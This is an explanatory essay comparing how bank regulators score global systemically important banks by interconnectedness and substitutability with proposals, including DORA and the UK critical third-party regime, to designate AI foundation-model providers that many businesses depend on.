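# Dependence on AI Providers Compared with Interconnectedness and Substitutability in Banking

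## How bank regulators score interconnectedness and substitutability

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains once, at great cost, and that serves as the base for many applications. A provider is a company that develops such a model and gives others access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Many customers have no copy of the model, so their software sends requests to the provider and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). A downstream application is any product or internal system that needs the provider's model to work, such as an insurer's claims tool or a shop's website chatbot.

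Many businesses now rely on a small number of AI models, which invites a comparison with banking. Since the financial crisis that began in 2007, bank regulators have identified the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, called global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and required them to hold extra capital. Regulators look partly at interconnectedness, meaning how far one bank's trouble spreads to others through the links between them, and at substitutability, meaning how quickly and cheaply customers could get the same service elsewhere. Both terms seem to fit an AI provider that thousands of applications depend on. Whether they fit well enough to measure providers in the same way, and to put extra duties on the highest scorers, depends on what the bank method counts and how it turns those counts into an obligation.

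The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes minimum standards for banks, designed the scoring method and calculates the scores. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009 in response to the crisis, publishes the list each November. Reuters reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) that the 2026 list has 29 banks and that its membership has not changed since 2023.

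### Impact and probability of failure

A bank acting in its own interest has little reason to consider the harm its failure would do to others, and expecting a state rescue can lead it to take even more risk. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its rulebook in force since January 2021, starts from this problem. It defines systemic importance as the impact a bank's failure can have on the global financial system and the wider economy, regardless of how likely that failure is.

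Lenders estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default by the loss given default, the part of the money they would not get back. The G-SIB score corresponds to the second factor, but for the whole financial system instead of a single lender.

Two banks with identical business therefore get identical scores even if one is well run and the other reckless. A bank cannot get off the list by showing that it is safe. Supervisors who want to depart from the score must also base their arguments on the impact of a bank's failure, and they may not cite the quality of a country's arrangements for winding up a failed bank.

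The remedy, however, is extra capital, which makes failure less likely by letting a bank absorb larger losses. The damage if the bank fails anyway stays much the same. The FSB leads separate work on reducing that damage through better ways to rescue or wind up large banks. Assessing an AI provider in the same way would begin with what stops working when its models do, and a good record of reliability would not count in its favour.

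In *Global systemically important banks* (2013), the standard that the current chapter updates, the Basel Committee chose to measure impact with a set of indicators that banks can report from their own books. It decided against using a quantitative model to estimate each bank's contribution to systemic risk, because such models were at a very early stage and might miss some of the ways in which a bank matters.

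### The categories and their indicators

The score uses thirteen indicators in five categories, each worth 20% of the total: size, cross-jurisdictional activity, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability come from an October 2009 report to the G20 by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the FSB. The Committee added cross-jurisdictional activity because it wanted a list of *global* banks, and complexity because a complicated bank takes more time and money to wind up.

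Size has one indicator, the bank's total exposures. Cross-jurisdictional activity has two, the bank's claims and its liabilities outside its home country, each weighted at 10%. Complexity has three, each weighted at 6.67%: the face value of derivatives the bank trades privately, assets so rarely traded that the bank must estimate their value, and securities it holds for trading or sale. The remaining seven indicators measure interconnectedness and substitutability, the two categories that matter most for the comparison with AI.

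| Category | Indicator | Share of total score | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system assets | 6.67% | What other financial institutions owe the bank |
| Interconnectedness | Intra-financial system liabilities | 6.67% | What the bank owes other financial institutions |
| Interconnectedness | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | The bank's own bonds, shares and similar paper in investors' hands |
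| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | Securities that the bank keeps safe and administers for clients |
| Substitutability | Payments activity | 6.67% | Payments that the bank sends over the year |
| Substitutability | Underwritten transactions | 3.33% | New shares and bonds that the bank helps issuers to sell |
| Substitutability | Trading volume | 3.33% | The bank's buying and selling of securities already in circulation |

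The Committee scores interconnectedness because financial institutions are linked by a network of contracts, so distress at one makes distress at others more likely. The category has three indicators. A bank's liabilities to other financial institutions count because those lenders may lose money if it fails. Its assets count because the institutions that borrowed from it may lose a source of funding. The third indicator, securities outstanding, covers investors who hold the bank's securities. The 2013 standard introduced it to replace a wholesale funding ratio.

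All three interconnectedness indicators are totals in euros. A bank that owes €100 billion to one counterparty gets the same score as a bank that owes €1 billion to each of a hundred, although distress would probably spread differently in the two cases. The indicators measure a bank's total contractual exposure to the rest of the financial system, regardless of which institutions are on the other side.

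The Committee gives two reasons for scoring substitutability. First, when a bank with a larger role in a line of business, or in infrastructure such as payment systems, fails, it leaves a larger gap in service and less money flows through the markets it served. Second, customers of a bank with a large market share are likely to pay more to find the same service elsewhere. Custody and payments are the clearest examples. A pension fund whose custodian collapses still needs somebody to hold its securities, and a firm whose bank stops sending payments still has to pay wages. Underwriting covers the market for newly issued securities, which companies and governments use to raise money.

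Trading volume is the newest indicator. The Basel Committee (2017) proposed it in a consultation that March and added it to the method in the July 2018 revision. It covers the secondary market, where investors trade securities with one another, and so complements underwriting. The two indicators now share the 6.67% weight that underwriting used to have alone.

These four indicators use market share as a proxy for how many days a client would need to move to another bank and whether another bank has room for the business, but they measure neither directly. Market share is a reasonable guess for a custodian with a fifth of the world's assets, but the Committee says only that the cost of switching is "likely to be higher" where the failed bank had the larger share. The size and substitutability categories also overlap, since the Committee counts size partly because other banks cannot quickly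 replace the activities of a very large one.

### From market share to extra capital

Each indicator score is the bank's share of a total, in basis points (hundredths of a percent):

**indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000**

The sample consists of the 75 largest banks in the world, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any that national supervisors add. Each indicator score is the bank's share of the sample total in basis points, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. A category score is the average of its indicator scores, with half weight for underwriting and trading volume, and the total score is the average of the five category scores. If no category had a ceiling, a bank that was the only one in the sample would score 10,000.

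The scores are relative, so a bank whose business stays the same can score higher one year because the others shrank. The Basel Committee first planned to fix the sample totals for three years at a time, which would have given banks a stable target. It dropped this plan because it could not remove the effect of exchange-rate movements, and because scores would have jumped whenever the totals were updated. The totals now change every year, but the Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks* (2025), lists the thresholds that a score has to cross as fixed at end-2012.

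The December 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* includes a worked example for a hypothetical bank. This version has twelve indicators because trading volume had not yet been added. The bank has €2,000 billion of the sample's €80,000 billion in total exposures, a share of 2.5%, so its size score is 250. It also holds €20,000 billion of the sample's €100,000 billion in assets under custody, a share of 20%, so its score on that indicator is 2,000.

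| Category | Indicator scores | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300 (assets), 125 (liabilities), 200 (securities) | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500 (payments), 2,000 (custody), 10 (underwriting) | 836.7, cut to 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.7 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 |
| **Total with the cap** | | **282.5, rounded to 283** |
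| **Total without the cap** | | **349.8, rounded to 350** |

The cut in the third row comes from a rule that caps a bank's substitutability score at 500. No other category has a cap. Under the current weights, the bank would still have 283 points in total with the cap. Without it, the bank would have at least 350, because payments, custody and underwriting alone would give it a substitutability score of 835, before adding trading volume.

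The effect of the 67 points on a bank's capital requirement depends on the buckets. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 points, and every further 100 points move it up a bucket. Each bucket has its own capital requirement, expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The bank must meet the requirement with common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses first. The last column of the table below gives the number of banks on the 2026 list, which appears in full in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

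| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | none |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JP Morgan) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

The cap puts the hypothetical bank in bucket 2, where it must hold extra equity equal to 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, instead of bucket 3, where the requirement is 2.0%. The difference is €5 billion of equity for every €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets.

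The Committee keeps bucket 5 empty to discourage the bank nearest to it from growing into it. If a bank did, the Committee would add a sixth bucket at 4.5%, so that there would always be a higher charge to deter further growth. The Committee set the percentages and the cutoff without a formula. In the 2013 standard, it describes them as a policy judgment informed by several empirical analyses.

Supervisors can override the result by adding a bank that scores below 130 or by placing a bank in a different bucket from the one its score indicates. The Committee expects this to be rare and asks for documented, verifiable evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its requirement than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise it. The FSB and the national authorities then make the final decision in consultation with the Committee.

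The scores rely on data that banks supply and national authorities check. Banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their thirteen indicators. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, the cutoff and the bucket thresholds, as it did for the previous year's list (Basel Committee, 2025), so an outsider can recompute a bank's score. Fewer banks may soon have to report, as raising the threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 of them (Walker, 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*).

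The data have a known weakness: they have mostly described a bank's position on the last day of its financial year. A bank can trim its business for a few days around that date and then build it up again, which regulators call window-dressing. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed that banks report averages over the whole year instead (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024), and on 16 October 2026 it published final amendments on window-dressing (Basel Committee, 2026).

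The process is also slow. The 2025 list used data from the end of 2024, and the requirements in the November 2026 list take effect on 1 January 2028.

### The cap on substitutability

The Committee introduced the cap in 2013, after running its method on data for 2009 to 2011 and finding that substitutability influenced the results more than intended for banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. It gave every category the same weight, but equal weights produce equal influence only if market shares are spread about equally in each category. The hypothetical bank, for example, has 2.5% of the sample's exposures but 20% of its custody assets. A few firms do most of the business in services like custody, so they have large market shares and therefore high scores. Scores for foundation model providers would probably be skewed in the same way, because that market also has few big sellers.

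The Committee explained the cap as a way to keep the categories in balance. It did not argue that losing a dominant custodian would do less harm than the uncapped score implied, and critics can fairly say that the score reflected a real risk.

The substitutability score is capped at 500, which adds at most 100 points to a bank's total, and the cutoff for G-SIB status is 130. A bank that was irreplaceable but unremarkable in every other respect could not become a G-SIB on its score, so supervisors would have to add it by judgment. Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, whose main business is custody, are both on the list, in the lowest bucket.

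Second, while a bank remains above the cap, changes in its share of these services don't affect its score. A bank with 15% of the sample's custody assets reaches the cap on that indicator alone. The hypothetical bank's custody business takes it past the cap, so it could give up its entire payments business and still score 283. It could also double its share of payments without needing more capital. The method therefore gives the banks that are hardest to replace no reason to become easier to replace, unless they reduce their share of these services by a lot.

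The trade publication Risk.net reported in *Substitutability cap keeps JP Morgan out of top G-Sib bucket* that the cap had helped JP Morgan more than any other G-SIB, at a time when the bank's uncapped score was the highest on record. Without the cap, the bank would have been in the 3.5% bucket that the Committee wants to keep empty. Another Risk.net analysis, *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, found that the cap had also spared Citi a higher requirement and had benefited JP Morgan for a tenth consecutive year.

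The Basel Committee promised in 2013 to reconsider the cap at the first three-year review, and in March 2017 it proposed removing it. The revision that followed kept the cap and, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling noted, left the framework's structure unchanged. The Committee said it would look for other ways to measure substitutability in the next review so that it could remove the cap then. In 2021 it proposed replacing the three-year reviews with continuous monitoring, under which it would consider changes only on evidence of material deficiencies or unintended consequences. Risk.net has described the review as stalled. A new consultation on the methodology opened on 16 October 2026, alongside the amendments on window-dressing, but the cap still applies for now.

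The FSB list sets the extra capital for banks outside the United States, while the Federal Reserve sets it for American banks using its own scoring. Under the Federal Reserve's 2015 rule, a bank also calculates a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding, and holds whichever surcharge is higher. JP Morgan's American surcharge was double its Basel one, according to Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring*. That makes it 5% rather than 2.5%, well above the 3.5% that an uncapped Basel score would have brought. On these figures, the substitutability cap has changed JP Morgan's Basel bucket but not the capital the bank must hold. Six American banks now face higher surcharges at home than under Basel, and the gap is the widest on record, although reforms at the Federal Reserve could narrow it, as Walker (2026)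 reported on 2 December in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*.

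## The case for designating AI providers by how many others depend on them

Some legal scholars want regulators to assess technology companies as the Basel Committee assesses banks, by how much damage would follow if they stopped working. The companies whose failure would do the most damage would take on extra duties, even if they had done nothing wrong. Kevin Werbach and David Zaring developed this idea at length in *Systemically Important Technology* (2023), an article in the *Texas Law Review*. Their main examples are cloud services, domain names and social networks, so applying the argument to AI providers takes some further steps.

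### Designation outside finance

Werbach and Zaring focus on the harm that would follow if a large technology company failed, whereas American debates about speech, market power and privacy, the usual topics, concern harm that a company does while it thrives. Most smaller online services, for instance, let the largest platforms handle their logins. A competition authority might ask whether this gives Google too much power, but Werbach and Zaring say no agency is responsible for asking what would stop working without Google.

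Regulators normally set a standard of conduct and then look for companies that break it. Werbach and Zaring would instead have them first identify the companies that matter most and then examine how they behave, because conduct that is harmless in most businesses can be dangerous in one that many others rely on. For example, retiring an old model at a month's notice would be ordinary for a software company, but an AI provider that did so could break thousands of applications.

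They propose that regulators designate "systemically important network institutions" (SINIs) and watch them more closely than other companies. The designations would start from the factors that American regulators use for financial firms, including size, interconnectedness, substitutability and leverage (how much a firm relies on borrowed money). They also propose that federal technology regulators meet regularly in a Technology Stability Oversight Council (TechSOC) to look for systemic risks. TechSOC would follow the model of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the financial crisis because regulators had failed to see the dangers building up in housing and complex derivatives. The Treasury Secretary chairs the financial council, which has other members from various federal agencies and can designate nonbank firms such as insurers.

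Not every factor used to designate banks applies to technology companies. Werbach and Zaring concede that technology has no single measure equivalent to capital in banking. Apple's tens of billions of dollars in cash make it safer because the money is its own profit, whereas a bank mostly handles other people's money. Leverage is therefore a poor guide to a technology company's importance, which is better judged by size, interconnectedness and substitutability.

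They also argue that designation has worked in finance, since the regime passed the test of the pandemic "with flying colors". Banks did hold up in 2020, but central banks and governments were supporting markets on an enormous scale, so the episode is weaker evidence for designation than they suggest.

Financial regulators could in principle designate technology providers themselves. In 2019 a former Amazon employee got into data on 106 million people that Capital One, an American bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. Two members of Congress then asked the Treasury to designate cloud providers as systemically important "financial market utilities", but it declined. Werbach and Zaring think that technology needs its own council, partly because courts might see designation by financial regulators as overreach. The Supreme Court had recently struck down a federal workplace vaccination rule and a ban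 on evictions for going beyond the agencies' powers. They also doubt that bank supervisors are the right people to understand social media platforms and domain name registrars.

Carl Öhman and Nikita Aggarwal had already coined the term "systemically important technology institution" in the *Internet Policy Review*, where they explored what Facebook's failure would mean and called for more research on the parallel with finance. Facebook is hard to replace partly because a user who leaves loses touch with everyone who stays, so people would have to move together. A company that sends text to a foundation model and gets text back can leave on its own, so the case for designating AI providers has to rest on some other reason why customers are stuck.

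In *On the Systemic Importance of Digital Platforms*, an Oxford Law Blogs post about their own paper, Lindsay Sain Jones and Tim Samples say they think this approach gives too much attention to failure. They point out that American law already allows regulators to designate a healthy financial institution whose ongoing activities threaten stability. They would count a platform's continuing harms toward designation, from election interference to effects on mental health. Their standard would cover an AI provider whose model never went down but gave all its users bad answers. It would also depart from the Basel definition, which counts only the damage from failure.

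### Small companies that matter a great deal

The best evidence in *Systemically Important Technology* comes from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who tried to measure systemic importance across the whole economy. Companies listed in the United States must disclose any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. The researchers used these disclosures to map who supplies whom, then estimated the total economic loss if each company's revenue fell by 1%.

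Amazon came first, with a loss of $77 billion, ahead of every bank. Apple was sixth. But GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, ranked first by loss per dollar of revenue. A 1% fall in its revenue would cost the economy $4 billion. Workday, which sells software for personnel departments, was in the top twenty.

Werbach and Zaring conclude that regulators who look only at the largest companies will miss some important ones, and that the failure of a company like GoDaddy is easier to imagine than that of one like Amazon. The Basel method can also miss a small bank with a vital role, because it scores such a bank only if a national supervisor adds it to the sample. The equivalent in AI might be a little-known company whose software passes requests from many applications to the large providers.

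The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. Werbach and Zaring put GoDaddy's annual revenue at $220 million, and on that figure a loss of $2.2 million would cost the economy about 1,800 times as much, which is hard to believe. They also stress that the researchers meant to demonstrate a method, not to list the companies that pose a systemic threat. The method would need different data for AI providers, because disclosures of customers that account for more than 10% of sales would reveal few of the thousands of small businesses that rely on one model.

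### The argument applied to foundation models

Put in terms of foundation models, the argument has four premises:

1. Many businesses depend on the same provider.
2. Few providers can offer a comparable model.
3. A business that loses its provider cannot replace it quickly.
4. The provider bears only a small part of the cost of its own failure.

If all four are true, regulators should identify the providers with the most dependents and put extra duties on them in advance, since Werbach and Zaring argue that building in resilience early costs far less than a rescue. A model's capability would matter only indirectly. An old model that ten thousand applications use would count for more than a new, highly capable one with a hundred customers.

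The premise that many others depend on a provider fits foundation models at least as well as the original examples, because their providers sell access so that others can build on it. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in a speech that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. But the number of users is only an upper limit on the number of dependents. Lagarde added that most current uses involve limited autonomy, and a bank that uses a model to summarise documents can go back to reading them.

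It is also unclear what kind of dependence should count. Werbach and Zaring describe systemic risk as contagion, in which one institution's failure spills over to others. They therefore exclude most data breaches, because a breach at one company does not usually cause a breach at another, even if both run the same faulty software. Yet they include cloud outages, which hit many customers directly and at once. Losing a foundation model looks more like a cloud outage. Large AI providers easily qualify if a shared supplier is enough, but if failures must spread from one company to another, supporters of designation still have to show that they would.

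Werbach and Zaring note that where many small firms compete, the failure of one is unlikely to disrupt the market. People who buy foundation models for banks don't see that kind of market. According to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*, the Bank of England's AI Consortium, in which UK financial leaders discuss the technology, found that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision". Alternatives can be scarce both for models and for the computing power behind them. If the consortium is right, breaking up a provider would do little lasting good, because the same characteristics would concentrate the market again. That would be a reason to make large providers more resilient rather than smaller.

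The number of dependents would hardly matter if all of them could move to another provider within the hour, so the case for designation must also show that replacement is slow. Werbach and Zaring's discussion of Zoom illustrates why. They find it hard to imagine how businesses and schools could have functioned without Zoom in 2020 and 2021. But they also name Skype, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet as competitors that grew quickly in the same period, and they describe "Zoom, or something like it" as essential. Zoom itself may therefore not have been essential, even though video calls were.

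Lagarde's more recent example was from June 2026, when a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, abruptly cutting off Europe. The general-use model came back weeks later, while the other stayed limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Customers can evidently lose a model for weeks even when its provider is healthy. The harm to them depends on how quickly they could switch to an alternative, which can't be inferred from the length of the suspension.

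Cloud contracts often free the provider from liability for technical failures, as Werbach and Zaring point out. If an AI provider had similar terms, a failure would lose it some fees and goodwill, while its customers would lose sales and their customers would go without the service. Better contract terms would not protect this last group, because they have no contract with the provider. Werbach and Zaring describe a similar problem with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which collapsed in 2008. In their account, the authorities weighed the price of a rescue against the direct losses from bankruptcy but left out the far larger cost to everyone else.

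Providers have strong reasons to avoid failure, since customers may leave after one bad week. Werbach and Zaring acknowledge that the largest platforms are highly motivated to prevent major data breaches. Their argument requires only that providers would be more motivated if they paid for all the damage, which is very likely true. It is harder to say whether the difference is large enough to justify a new regulator.

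### What financial authorities said in 2026

At the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he named cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI, the most capable models. He warned that these models could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and so undermine confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). He wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier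 AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, 2026).

Supporters of designation can fairly cite Bailey on the danger of relying on a few suppliers. But he was writing about technology suppliers in general, and in that passage he mentions AI mainly as a tool for attacking them. The same reasoning would apply to a cloud company that sold no AI.

Another of Bailey's warnings is closer to interconnectedness in the Basel sense. AI companies and the major cloud companies increasingly invest in one another, and he thought these links could carry shocks across markets and borders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). The indicators for banks were built to capture financial links of this kind.

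Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of models, and asked financial firms to ensure they could recover from an attack and that their critical technology suppliers were resilient. The FSB's press release (2026) does not request the designation of AI providers, and adds only that the FSB is looking at what steps it can take within its mandate.

In November, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) included a more detailed study, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), of how banks, asset managers and other companies use AI. In the review's foreword, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers".

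The method was to combine recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) described it. The study also introduced an indicator of how exposed companies are to the opportunities and risks of AI. Its main findings were:

- About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Northern countries were ahead of southern and eastern ones.
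- A sizeable share of companies were exposed to AI-related opportunities and risks, mainly in information technology and finance.
- Financial institutions could face the same risks through a concentrated group of model and cloud providers, even if they used AI for different tasks. They were also exposed through companies whose business AI was changing.
- On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions in August 2025, up from 27% in January.

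The last figure is relevant to dependence because a firm that has completely handed over a task may find it harder to take back. However, the figure comes from one company's chatbot and is weak evidence about the software that businesses connect through an API. The adoption figures show how many enterprises use AI, but a regulator who wanted to rank providers would need to know which provider each enterprise uses and for what. The ECB study wanted authorities to gather better information about how firms use AI, to oversee critical providers more closely, and to adapt supervision and the safeguards in financial markets.

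The request for stronger oversight goes further than a warning, but it covers only suppliers to financial firms and falls well short of a SINI list for the whole economy. Another chapter of the same ECB review found that about a fifth of euro area banks' cyber incidents began at outside providers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). The ECB added that moving to large providers could make banks more resilient, because these companies often have privileged access to the frontier models that are best at cybersecurity and know how to use them. A concentrated market could therefore have fewer but more severe failures. Under the Basel definition, only the greater severity would count towards a provider's score.

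The other European bodies were at least as cautious. Lagarde, who also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks across the EU financial system, wanted authorities to ensure that firms plan timely responses to attacks. The board's scientific advisers had asked for a "thoughtful and measured policy approach" that might include changes to the rules for financial firms (ESRB, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, 2025).

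These authorities are all responsible for finance, so the fact that they have not proposed designation across the economy is weak evidence against the idea. A hospital or retailer that depends on an AI provider is outside their remit, which is part of why Werbach and Zaring want a separate council. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee has gone further than the FSB or the ECB by recommending designation, though only for AI and cloud providers critical to the financial sector.

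## The case for leaving dependence to the regulators of each sector

The argument for limiting designation to one sector is that a supplier matters because of what its customers use it for, so the authority that already regulates a particular use should decide how much the supplier matters to that use. Suppose one bank uses a foundation model to draft marketing emails and another uses it to screen payments for fraud. A simple count of dependent firms would treat the two banks alike, but if the model goes down for a day, the first bank sends its emails late, while the second has to hold up payments or let them through unchecked.

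To judge how bad an outage would be, a regulator has to know which function would stop, how long people can manage without it and what staff could do by hand in the meantime. Bank supervisors have this information about banks or can demand it. They can also require banks to keep a fallback model or procedure for when the main provider is unavailable. The council that Werbach and Zaring propose would have to learn how banks, hospitals and retailers each use a model before it could say which providers matter most.

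British financial authorities take much the same view of AI. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the Bank's approach to regulation as technology-agnostic in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), so a bank has to manage its risks properly whatever tools it uses. Laws in the EU and the UK also let financial regulators designate critical third parties, suppliers they oversee directly because many financial firms rely on them. Neither law was written for AI, but both already provide for measuring dependence on suppliers.

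### How the EU identifies critical suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to withstand technology failures and recover from them. It also gives new powers to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. The ESAs can designate a supplier of information and communication technology (ICT) as critical. Article 31 has four criteria:

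1. the effect that a large-scale failure at the supplier would have on financial services
2. the systemic importance of the financial firms that rely on it
3. how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
4. how hard it would be to replace.

A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair a firm's finances or the continuity of its services. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turned the criteria into a two-step procedure. The ESAs first check suppliers against numerical thresholds, and a supplier must pass every test in this table to reach the second step.

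| Test | What the ESAs count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic impact | Share of all firms of one type (such as insurers) that use the supplier for critical or important functions, and those firms' share of that type's assets | At least 10% on both |
| Important banks | Systemically important banks that use the supplier for such functions | One global bank, or three others, or one other with a score above 3,000 |
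| Other important firms | Firms that national authorities consider systemic | One exchange or similar market infrastructure, or three firms of other kinds |
| Substitutability | Share of firms of one type that have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, and share that would find it highly difficult to move | At least 10% on either |

The third criterion has no row of its own because the Commission built it into the others, which count a customer only if it uses the supplier for a critical or important function. A bank that uses generative AI only to summarise documents would therefore not count towards a provider's total.

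The second row links supplier designation to the bank rules. The EU's category of global systemically important institutions corresponds to the G-SIBs, so a supplier with just one customer in that category passes the test on important banks.

In the Basel average, a high score for size can make up for a low one for substitutability, but DORA does not allow this. A supplier with thousands of customers who could all easily switch would fail the fourth test and escape designation. Designation of an AI provider would therefore depend as much on how quickly its users could switch as on how many it had. DORA also gives designated suppliers no score or bucket, so the ESAs do not have to judge how much more important one is than another.

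The thresholds can produce odd results. In a hypothetical market of 200 insurers, 80 use the same AI provider. Fifty use it only to draft letters, and the other 30 use it to decide claims, which is a critical function. Only those 30 count, so the provider's share is 15%, and if they hold 22% of the market's assets, the provider passes the first test. If 18 of the 30 would find it highly difficult to move, they make up 60% of the insurers that depend on the provider but only 9% of all insurers, so the provider fails the substitutability test unless it passes for some other type of firm. Two more insurers in the same position would bring the 9% to 10%. In a category with only a dozen firms, two customers are enough to pass the 10% mark by number.

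#### How the ESAs judge substitutability

The ESAs assess substitutability from the customer's side, whereas the Basel Committee infers it from market share. They consider whether another supplier has the capacity to take over the service, and whether the customer could move even if one did. For suppliers that pass the first step, the ESAs then make a judgment without fixed thresholds. The European Commission wants them to consider how many suppliers are active in the market, whether other solutions exist for the same service, and what it would cost to migrate data and computing work.

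At this second step, the ESAs also consider how severely losing the service would affect the firms that use it, whether those firms depend on one another, and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors as other suppliers. A firm may not know that it relies on its supplier's suppliers, which is called nth-party dependence. The ESAs can also designate subcontractors.

The data come from registers of information, in which DORA requires every financial firm to list its contracts for ICT services. The registers are a better source than the sales disclosures that the RAND researchers used, because they include small contracts as well as large ones and identify the functions that each contract supports. However, firms fill in the registers themselves, and some may understate how hard it would be to leave a supplier, to avoid difficult questions from their supervisors. The ESAs may use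 other data to check.

#### The first list and its consequences

The ESAs published their first list of critical providers on 18 November 2025, after the candidates had a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PwC Legal names the 19 companies on the list, which include Amazon Web Services and Tata Consultancy Services.

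According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA*, each designated supplier must name a legal entity, ideally an EU subsidiary, as its overseer's contact and pay an annual fee. The overseer examines how the supplier manages risk, reports incidents, secures its systems and handles subcontractors, and can recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to make them must explain why. Regulators can then publicise the refusal and, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend the service or end their contracts. This threat is weak because suppliers are designated partly on the grounds that their customers would struggle to leave.

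Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that some risk managers also doubted how much control the list gives EU authorities over American cloud companies, even with some of their European subsidiaries on it. But outside suppliers caused about a third of the ICT failures in the first annual DORA report, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it supports watching suppliers in general but is little evidence about AI.

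### How the UK chooses critical third parties

The British regime grew out of worries about cloud computing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud and other suppliers could increase those risks unless regulators oversaw the suppliers more directly. Parliament gave regulators the powers to do so in 2023.

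The Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the statute requires the Treasury to consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of financial firms that use them. There are no numerical thresholds. The statute does not mention how hard the supplier would be to replace, although an outage at an easily replaced supplier would be unlikely to threaten the financial system.

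The Treasury normally acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. It invites the company to respond, usually within three months, and generally decides within three months after that. Parliament neither debates nor approves the decision. The Treasury designates the company and tells it which of its services count as material, but the regulators oversee only those services.

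The UK regime leaves more to judgment than DORA does. The Treasury can act on a danger that a 10% threshold would miss, but a company that thinks it should not be on the list has no figure to dispute. Outsiders also cannot work out how close an AI provider is to designation.

The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect three days later. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named the subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle that serve British customers. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, quoted in the law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026), the Treasury said the four are the largest cloud suppliers to UK finance. It added that designation implies no judgment on the "quality, security or reliability"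 of a supplier's services. A bank's G-SIB score likewise implies no judgment on the quality of the bank's services.

On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is the world's largest asset manager, but it is on the list for Aladdin, the software it supplies to other investment firms. Form3 processes payments for banks and runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. It was designated despite this safeguard and its modest size. The Treasury still expects the total to remain small.

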